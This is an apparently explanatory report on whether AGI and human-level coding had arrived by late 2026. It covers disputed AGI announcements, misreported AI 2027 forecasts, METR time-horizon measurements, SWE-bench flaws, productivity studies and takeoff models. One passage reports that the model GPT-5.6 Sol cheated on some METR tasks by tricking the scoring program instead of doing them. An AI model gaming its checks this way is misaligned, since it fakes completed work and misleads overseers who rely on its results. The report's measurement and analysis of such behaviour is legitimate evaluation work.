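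On September 6, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that his post also promised more chips for training and running AI, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

Huang had announced AGI before, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that it already existed (Fortune, 2026). Fridman had asked about an unusual test, whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Then, on an earnings call before Astra's release, Huang called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot.

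Huang may believe all of this, but every version suits a company that sells chips. If AGI has arrived, customers should buy more computing power to use it, and if the milestone is senseless, they shouldn't wait for it before buying. Yet investors seem to have taken little notice of the September post, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why. Their indifference is a small piece of evidence against the view that whoever announces AGI can move valuations.

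Neither executive named a test that Astra had passed, so the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with tests others had proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) covers Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which it has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also covers ten tasks chosen by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra had relevant results for some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested it on others. The AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists.

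It also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the executives' statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalize and check it. Someone who thinks AGI can consist of many systems might count the proof as evidence for AGI, but it isn't evidence that Astra alone is AGI.

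Brockman had come closer to giving a test for AGI earlier in 2026. In a podcast summarized in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he predicted AGI within a couple of years. He expected it to be uneven, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. Benchmark designers choose hard tasks, so Astra may fail less often at ordinary office work. Still, the score is weak support for "almost any", and his announcement looks premature by his earlier description.

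Critics can also change the threshold. Marcus fairly objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI and then turned to the ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Someone scoring an old forecast of AGI for 2026 would get one answer from Huang and another from Marcus, with no rule for choosing between them unless the forecaster had written one down.

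### The argument in Nature

A more careful version of the same dispute had taken place earlier in the year. In February 2026, Nature published the essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concluded that some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, explains that they applied the standard people use for one another, which requires neither perfection nor superintelligence.

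This argument has some merit, because we call people intelligent even though they don't know every field and sometimes make silly mistakes. Chen and colleagues also object to skeptics who respond to each AI success by predicting failure at the next harder task. These skeptics aren't making much of a prediction if no result could change their minds.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in Nature. They argue, among other things, that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that others later weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks or the ability to do a lot of paid work. There was probably never one original standard. Musser thinks AI met some older definitions several years ago, and Aguilera Briones cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than 70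 definitions of intelligence.

Their argument about evidence is better. Similar behavior can come from very different processes, so a high score may not predict how a system will behave elsewhere. Pigeons trained to recognize photographs with people in them could pick out new photographs of people, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. In an experiment on judging news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as people did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to stay confident. An average score could hide that difference, which could matter a great deal to someone relying on the models' judgment.

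Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to economic definitions of AGI, but they confuse ability with economic effect themselves. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years as evidence against general intelligence. A small effect so far is weak evidence of what the technology can do, as it was with electricity in factories.

The two sides mostly disagree about what should count as AGI. Chen and colleagues have a strong case if behavior across many fields is enough, and the reply has one if AI must also be reliable in unfamiliar situations or reason in the right way. Forecasters could make progress on reliability by asking, for instance, when AI will withhold judgment as appropriately as people do in a fixed set of uncertain cases. They can't make similar progress on the view that intelligence depends on the underlying process unless someone says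 what observation would show that the process was the right one.

### How newspapers misread *AI 2027*

Newspapers caused other confusion in January 2026 when they compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a model's output based on Lifland's settings and mistook that output for Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project lists two more errors in its correction. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc. implied that the forecasters had been confident that a milestone would be reached in 2027, although *AI 2027* had emphasized their uncertainty. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted himself.

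The table compares each forecaster's median for AGI (in the sense of TED-AI) with his own earlier median.

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The delays count from the middle of the earlier year, because the group reads a forecast of "2028" as mid-2028. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new median would give a delay of seven and a half years, which is three times the change in Kokotajlo's forecast and more than twice the change in Lifland's.

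Some headlines also misstated which event had been forecast. The Guardian's said that an expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and Inc.'s said he had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. The forecasts were about when AI would reach certain abilities, and someone could expect AGI in 2027 while thinking that humanity would probably survive it.

The forecasters accept part of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They have since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website. When they wrote to the publications, only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

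This episode is weaker evidence against the term AGI than it might seem. A more specific milestone might have stopped headline writers from turning a forecast about ability into one about extinction. But a reporter covering a forecast about automated coders could just as easily confuse the mode with the median, or Lifland with Kokotajlo. Without the term, people would still need to say whose forecast it is and which statistic it reports. Forecasters would also need to say whether the date assumes that no catastrophe comes first, and whether it is their independent impression or takes other people's opinions into account.

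### A destination that is clear from far away

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has defended the term by comparing AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. The destination is clear from far away and becomes vague only on arrival. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know at the start whether the trip ends in Oakland or San Jose, since the roads are the same for most of the way, but does need an address once close to the coast.

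Kokotajlo's forecasts show how the choice of definition matters more as the forecast date gets closer. In 2018 they implied a median for AGI of very roughly 2070, which was 52 years away. A three-year difference between two definitions of AGI would have changed that wait by about 6%, which was negligible compared with his other uncertainties. In April 2026 his median for TED-AI was about three years away, so the same difference would double the wait or eliminate it.

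Three years either way would matter little to people with later forecasts, such as the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median was 2050. They can reasonably discuss AGI in general terms when asking whether to train more safety researchers or how schools should change over the next two decades.

But Irving's comparison assumes that the possible destinations are close together. If robots take 20 years longer than software to match people, a definition of AGI that includes physical work would be met 20 years later than one that doesn't. That is more like not knowing whether the trip from New York ends in San Francisco or Honolulu, a difference that matters before the driver sets out. So the term was never quite as clear from a distance as the comparison suggests, at least for people who expect machines to take much longer to match humans at physical work than at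 mental work.

The comparison to a road trip also doesn't answer the complaint about incentives. If AGI is vaguely defined, someone who benefits from declaring it early can do so at the first plausible sign of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to using AGI as a guide for research while it is still far off, and it may be the wrong goal even if researchers know how to move toward it.

Even if this defense is right, most of the critics' case still holds for forecasts of the next few years. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". If the term gets vaguer as AGI gets closer, the people who think AGI is closest have the most reason to name something more specific. A listener learns very little from a prediction in late 2026 that AGI is two years away, because AI passed Agüera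 y Arcas's threshold years ago and hasn't yet reached TED-AI. The forecaster also has to say which tasks the AI will do, how well and how reliably, and whether the forecast requires anyone to be using it.

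## Whether AI has already reached human level in coding

Like "AGI", "human-level coding" can refer to several milestones, although it sounds more specific. It can mean that an AI passes a programming test, finishes long tasks by itself, writes most of a company's code, makes engineers much faster, or could replace them. By late 2026 AI had reached some of these milestones and was well short of others.

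### Fixing bugs in a benchmark

For several years, AI companies mainly used SWE-bench Verified to compare their models' coding. It is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the AI gets the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and edits the code. The benchmark checks the result with the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix.

Scores rose quickly. When researchers released the original, larger SWE-bench in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of it. A commenter replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* put the best score on the Verified set at about 64% in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, and at 75% that August. Progress was slower than in the scenario, which had the score reaching 85% by the end of August.

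In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that isn't in the problem description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

Faulty tests make scores too low, but a model that saw the problems in training can score too high. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark, have faulty tests, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. To score higher, it would have to pass some of the faulty tests, either by luck or because it remembered the original fix. Scores above the mid-80s are therefore weak evidence that one model codes better than another. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed"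 in September 2026.

Code that passes every test can still be rejected. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected that the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions. If that rate applied to a model scoring 75%, only about 37% of its solutions would be good enough to use, half what a company relying on the test score would expect. This somewhat understates the AI's ability, since maintainers often send back people's first attempts too, and people then get to revise them.

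Even a model with a perfect score would be doing only a small part of an engineer's job, because someone has already noticed each bug, described it and decided it's worth fixing.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures time horizons on longer and more varied tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, using two existing task sets and 66 new, shorter tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers.

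METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long their successful attempts took. METR runs the AI six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and reads the horizon off the curve.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its METR time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo noted at the time. Employers would usually want a success rate above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

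The fitted curve gives a rough idea of how short that horizon might be. It assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. For GPT-5, making the task about 5.5 times as long cut the odds from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%). Extending the curve to shorter tasks, until the odds reach 99 to 1, gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. Nobody has tested whether the curve holds that far, but the estimate shows why an AI with a two-hour horizon can still need a lot of supervision.

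Retrying a failed task helps less than success rates suggest. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who learns which tasks belong to which group can get a lot of reliable work from such a model, but a person still has to do the third that it always fails.

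The table gives some of the main results.

| Model | 50% horizon | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 4 minutes | Difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | About 3 hours | An older set of tasks gave 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | The tasks were too easy to give an upper limit |
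| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | How to score cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week | Human times in the new tasks are mostly estimates |

The measurements became much less certain in 2026 because the models had begun to solve METR's hardest tasks. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had fewer long tasks than short ones and more often had to guess how long the long ones would take people. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

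A few tasks can also change the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most when it was published. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon, and improvement on those tasks might not carry over to other programming work.

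GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem because it cheated on some tasks. METR checks for runs in which a model tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task, and people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, Sol's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than 16 months of progress. The lowest figure is the most relevant to whether an AI can do an engineer's job, since an engineer who faked the test results would not have done the work. But it may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

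On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results, from tests with a longer set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had put her median for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of anything above about 40 hours, or one working week. Progress was therefore near the top of the range she thought likely.

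The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28 to 47% longer. ErnestScribbler couldn't test Kokotajlo's suspicion that METR timed more skilled people on the longer tasks, which, if true, could also change the doubling time.

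In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) doubts that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that took people half an hour were barely harder for AI than those that took two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was easier to achieve than it looked on METR's chart, but this criticism doesn't apply to the later growth from hours to days.

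### The same AIs at work

An AI with a time horizon of a week may still be unable to do a week of an engineer's job. METR compares AIs with people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An engineer who knows the code may be many times faster. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and don't involve dealing with colleagues. METR has found that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

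OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how many real assignments its agents completed by themselves. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that employees may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so October's agents might have scored differently on March's tasks.

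The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian article (2026) on the report, adds that they succeeded 29% of the time at building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. The agents did worst on these last two types of task, which are serious software projects. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

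Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Much of this gap may come from how people estimate the human time. Naam says that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If so, the working week of tasks that METR estimates at 50% success would take someone who knows the project about four hours, which is close to OpenAI's finding of 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. The same correction lowers the 80% estimates to 35–55 minutes, still several times Naam's figures. The two kinds of evidence may therefore be fairly consistent on what AI can do half the time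 but differ on what it can do reliably. This could happen if real jobs contain many short tasks that AI fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as not knowing what a colleague meant.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. Because Epoch AI is a research organization, this is better evidence about office work in general than about programming.

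METR's November tests included some work that a program can't score. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There were too few such tasks to show how soon AI will get good at them.

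### How much code AI writes

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. If human-level coding only means writing most of the code at a leading AI company, AI had reached that level by mid-2026.

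But these figures don't show how many engineers a company could do without. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, while an AI adds 400 lines of tests, scripts and charts that nobody would have written by hand. The AI's share is 80%, but the engineer has saved no time. If the AI instead writes 400 of the 500 lines that the engineer used to write, its share is also 80%, but the engineer has saved a lot of time.

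Even an AI that wrote all the code would save only the time that people used to spend writing it. If writing code took 30% of an engineer's week, and deciding what to build, reading code and talking to colleagues took the other 70%, the engineer could become at most 1.4 times as fast. For a larger speedup, the AI would have to take over some of the other work. By 2026 agents were doing some of it, such as finding bugs, running programs and reading unfamiliar code. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the Anthropic researchers interviewed by METR said that AI mainly assisted them and seldom contributed entirely by itself.

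The port of Bun shows how much code AI can produce under good conditions. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program for running JavaScript. Its developers had written it mainly in the programming language Zig, and AI ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days. A team of people would probably have needed many months.

Porting a program suits AI unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do, and engineers can run the same tests on both. An engineer supervised the Bun port, so it isn't an example of AI replacing the whole team. The port is good evidence that AI can write a large, complicated program when people can specify the result precisely, but much weaker evidence that AI could have designed Bun, which required working out what programmers wanted from a tool that didn't exist yet.

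### How much faster engineers work

Speed is a more direct measure of what AI adds, but the best-designed studies cover older models. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI slowed the developers down by 19%. Afterwards, they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

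Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and the models of early 2025. It is weak evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code, who have more to gain from AI, and very weak evidence about models released 18 months later.

In February 2026, METR reported problems with its attempt to repeat the experiment with newer models. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but the estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have had no effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI improves, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to risk being assigned to work without it.

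Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. (Infobae says the answers went up to 12 times.) The average was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

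The developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would only reduce 12x to 8x, so it can't explain the whole claim. A more likely problem is that AI lets people do things they would otherwise have skipped. If an employee asks AI for ten extra charts that would each have taken half a day to make by hand, the charts look like a week's extra work, but most of them may not be worth much.

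OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60% with AI must match the whole team without it, which implies that AI makes people about 1.7 times as productive. A 12x speedup would justify giving up about 92%.

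This calculation is rough, partly because losing colleagues also means losing their ideas and knowledge. That could make people reluctant to give up many of them even if AI had sped up their coding enormously. The answers also come from a different company, using different models. But 1.7x is close to Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2x for coding uplift, and both are far below what Anthropic's employees reported. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power.

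This survey is also the closest anyone has come to testing for an automated coder. An answer of 40% is well below the 100% that the milestone requires, even though going without people for three months is easier than going without them permanently.

Other studies count what programmers produce. He et al. (July 2026) found that developers' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, had risen to 2.09 times their baseline number. This count is better evidence than an employee's impression, but changes vary greatly in size and value, and developers may split their work into smaller pieces when AI makes each one easy. Someone also has to review the additional pull requests.

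According to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. The simplest explanation is that writing code was only one of the things holding releases back, and people still had to decide what to release, test it and find users. But some of the extra code may have made the releases better, and some may not have reached users yet.

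Definitions such as the superhuman coder also depend on cost, because the AI has to be much cheaper than an engineer. By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using agents that would cost an outside customer about $2,400 a day. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, which is more than most software engineers earn. Heavy use of AI therefore isn't yet a negligible expense beside an engineer's salary. This doesn't mean that an AI costs more than a person for the same task, since OpenAI pays less than its list prices and a researcher may have many agents working at once.

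### Which definitions AI has met

The verdicts in the table are judgments based on the evidence up to November 2026.

| Definition of human-level coding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solves most problems in SWE-bench Verified | Met | The best score was 75% by August 2025, though exposure in training may have helped |
| Completes half of well-specified software tasks that take a newcomer a full day | Met | METR's latest result is about a working week |
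| Completes 80% of software tasks that take a full day | Disputed | Estimates from METR's chart give six to nine hours, but Naam's figures for real work are 9 and 16 minutes |
| Writes most of the code at a leading AI company | Met | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, by the company's own count |
| Makes engineers at least twice as fast | Disputed | Anthropic's staff report about 12x, OpenAI's survey implies about 1.7x, and no controlled trial covers the latest models |
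| Does an engineer's ordinary tasks without help | Not met | OpenAI's agents finish 25% of tasks that involve writing code for running its models |
| Could replace all of a leading company's software engineers | Not met | OpenAI's research staff would give up 40% of their team to keep AI, not all of it |

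## How long the step from automated coding to AGI might take

Once AI can replace all of a leading company's software engineers, AGI in the sense of TED-AI might follow within months or take many years. Much of the disagreement about AGI dates is about the length of this step, and better definitions wouldn't settle it. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Tadepalli doubts that progress in AI research will carry over so easily to fields that need data of their own.

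### The stages after the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model divides this period into stages. An automated coder writes the code for experiments, while people still decide which experiments are worth running. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) writes the code and also has research taste. Lifland explained on AXRP that research taste includes picking experiments, interpreting results and setting the overall direction of research.

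| Milestone | What the AI has to do | What mainly decides how soon it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Match a team whose researchers all have the taste of the company's best, and also qualify as an automated coder | How much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how fast it improves |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one | Whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find |
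| TED-AI | Be able to take over 95% of remote jobs in the United States | The same, plus how well skill at AI research carries over to other work |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Do those jobs at a level that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best exceeds the median professional | The same as for TED-AI |

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is allowed only 1% of the company's computing power for choosing experiments, compared with 5% for coding, because companies now devote more human labor to coding. *AI 2027* set a much higher requirement: a SAR had to match 30 copies of each top researcher, all working 30 times as fast. Forecasts from early 2025 of when a SAR will arrive therefore aren't comparable with later ones.

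The group measures the gaps for the SIAR in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR has to be 9 above it. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion is that good, so the group imagines drawing researchers from an endless supply of parallel Earths. The definition is exact, but nobody could use it to check whether an AI was a SIAR.

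TED-AI is the first of these milestones that requires any skill outside AI research. The definition gives the AI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, so the company could train it for particular jobs. The AI must be able to do any 10% of the jobs at once, rather than all of them, with half the country's AI computing power.

The model converts research skill into general ability using a method the group itself calls very rough, which is a serious weakness in a forecast of AGI. Even if the model simulated research perfectly, its date for TED-AI would still depend on a guess about how good an AI that excels at research would be at tax law or architecture. Kokotajlo also wrote that he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when coding would be automated, and he didn't trust it very much on either.

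### Whether research can keep speeding itself up

Automated coding alone probably can't cause a very fast takeoff, because writing code faster doesn't give a company more chips to run it on. Lifland recalled that in the group's model, even unlimited coding labor would make research only about 15 times faster. After that, researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish.

Better taste helps with this problem because it gets more out of each experiment. In the model, an AI with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same computing power. If this produces AIs with still better taste, research could keep speeding up even with a fixed number of chips. But each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make, so the next improvement takes more work.

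In Lifland's median case from December, suppose AI software becomes ten times as efficient, so that one chip does the work of ten. AI's taste then improves enough to make research about 1.77 times as productive. But the next tenfold gain requires about 2.07 times as much research as the last one, so it takes about 1.17 times as long (2.07/1.77). Without more chips or better coding, progress would gradually slow.

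If the same gain in efficiency made research more than 2.07 times as productive, each tenfold gain would come sooner than the last. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity". It happened in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings. In 17%, progress sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*, where each doubling of the research speedup took about 70% as long as the one before. In other simulations, the takeoff stalled until the company got more computing power.

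Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how fast AI's taste improves. Kokotajlo's median for this parameter was 3.0 in April 2026, and Lifland's was 2.1. Replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland said that changing only this parameter from 3.0 to 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version would lengthen the step from automated coder to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. He called the parameter by far the most important one for takeoff.

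The calculation above suggests why. If the effect of better taste is proportional to this setting, using Kokotajlo's 3.0 with Lifland's other figures raises the gain in research productivity from 1.77 times to about 2.26 times, which is above the 2.07 needed for progress to speed up instead of slowing down. The two forecasters are on opposite sides of that threshold even though their settings aren't very far apart.

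The evidence for either number is thin. The group surveyed people about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones, then looked at how quickly AI had moved from median to top human performance in other fields. But people can only chart AI's progress in fields where they can score performance, and AI tends to improve fastest at tasks with clear scores. The estimate could therefore be too high for research taste, which is hard to score.

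In August 2026, Lifland nevertheless raised his setting from 2.1 to 2.3 because of an unpublished evaluation by a new organization, P-Zero Research. The preliminary results put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The same update to the forecasting model made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower, because it added the time needed to train a new AI with each improved method, which the group had previously ignored.

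### Forecasts of the gap

*AI 2027* used a simpler method. It estimated how long people working without the new AI would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by how much the AI would speed them up. In an example Lifland gave from memory, people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the superhuman coder would make research five times as fast, so the step would take about seven months. He thought the estimate of how long people would need without the AI was the weakest part, because it's hard even to know how to ask researchers about it.

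In April 2025, Lifland got his AGI date by adding one year to his median for the superhuman coder. Later forecasts give a range for the gap. The table includes AI research parity, a milestone used by Cotra and Greenblatt. It is reached when a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Step | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
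| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder to AGI | Medians 1 year apart |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder to ASI | 30% chance of less than 1 year, 60% of less than 3 years |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated coder to TED-AI | Median gap of about 1.25 years, with medians 3 years apart |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder to TED-AI | Medians about 1 year apart |
| Greenblatt | Early 2026 | AI research parity to TED-AI | Median gap of about 1.75 years, with medians about 3.5 years apart |

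The median time between two milestones can be much shorter than the difference between their median arrival dates. Suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in one, two or six years, and TED-AI is equally likely to take another one, two or six years after that. The median for each step is two years. But the total is seven years or more in five of the nine equally likely combinations, so the median arrival date for TED-AI is seven years from now. That is five years after the median date for the automated coder, although the median time between them is two years.

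Lifland and Greenblatt both warn against estimating the length of this step by subtracting one published median from another. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also thinks an early date for research parity would be a sign that progress is easy, so the next step would probably be quick too. Subtracting the medians will therefore tend to exaggerate how long forecasters expect the step to take.

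The AI Futures Project's model also links early dates for automated coding to fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if automated coding arrives late, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then, and the remaining steps might go extremely fast.

Both forecasters expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to ASI within a year and 43% within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. Most of the increase falls in the second and third years, since factories take longer to change than software. But he also told AXRP there was about a 20% chance that the step would take ten years or more.

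A forecaster can expect automated coding early and still expect a long wait for AGI. In April 2026, Greenblatt expected the automated coder somewhat sooner than Lifland did, and TED-AI somewhat later. He had originally placed his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but changed that description after looking at his numbers more closely. He says his views aren't very stable, so small differences between these forecasts shouldn't carry much weight.

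Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI will automate AI research from end to end. He thinks this would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". If he is right, a median of 1.25 or 1.75 years is more a summary of the forecaster's assumptions than a prediction to plan around.

### Why the gap might be long

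Code is unusually easy to check, because an AI can write tests for its own program, run them, and fix mistakes until the program passes. Greenblatt thought that by March 2026, public models could complete half of the software tasks that take people somewhere between a month and several years, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That is roughly 20 times the length of task that models could complete at the same success rate on METR's tasks.

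He had tried this himself. AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, though the code quality was low. When he had it improve something in AI research that experts had already optimized, it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and at choosing which ones to pursue.

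Even the software projects may be less impressive than they look, because the AI may be doing many short tasks rather than a single long one. One reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that a huge team could also complete such projects if each person worked for only a few days, picked one failing test and fixed it. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but noted that AIs may become especially good at dividing up work and leaving notes for each other.

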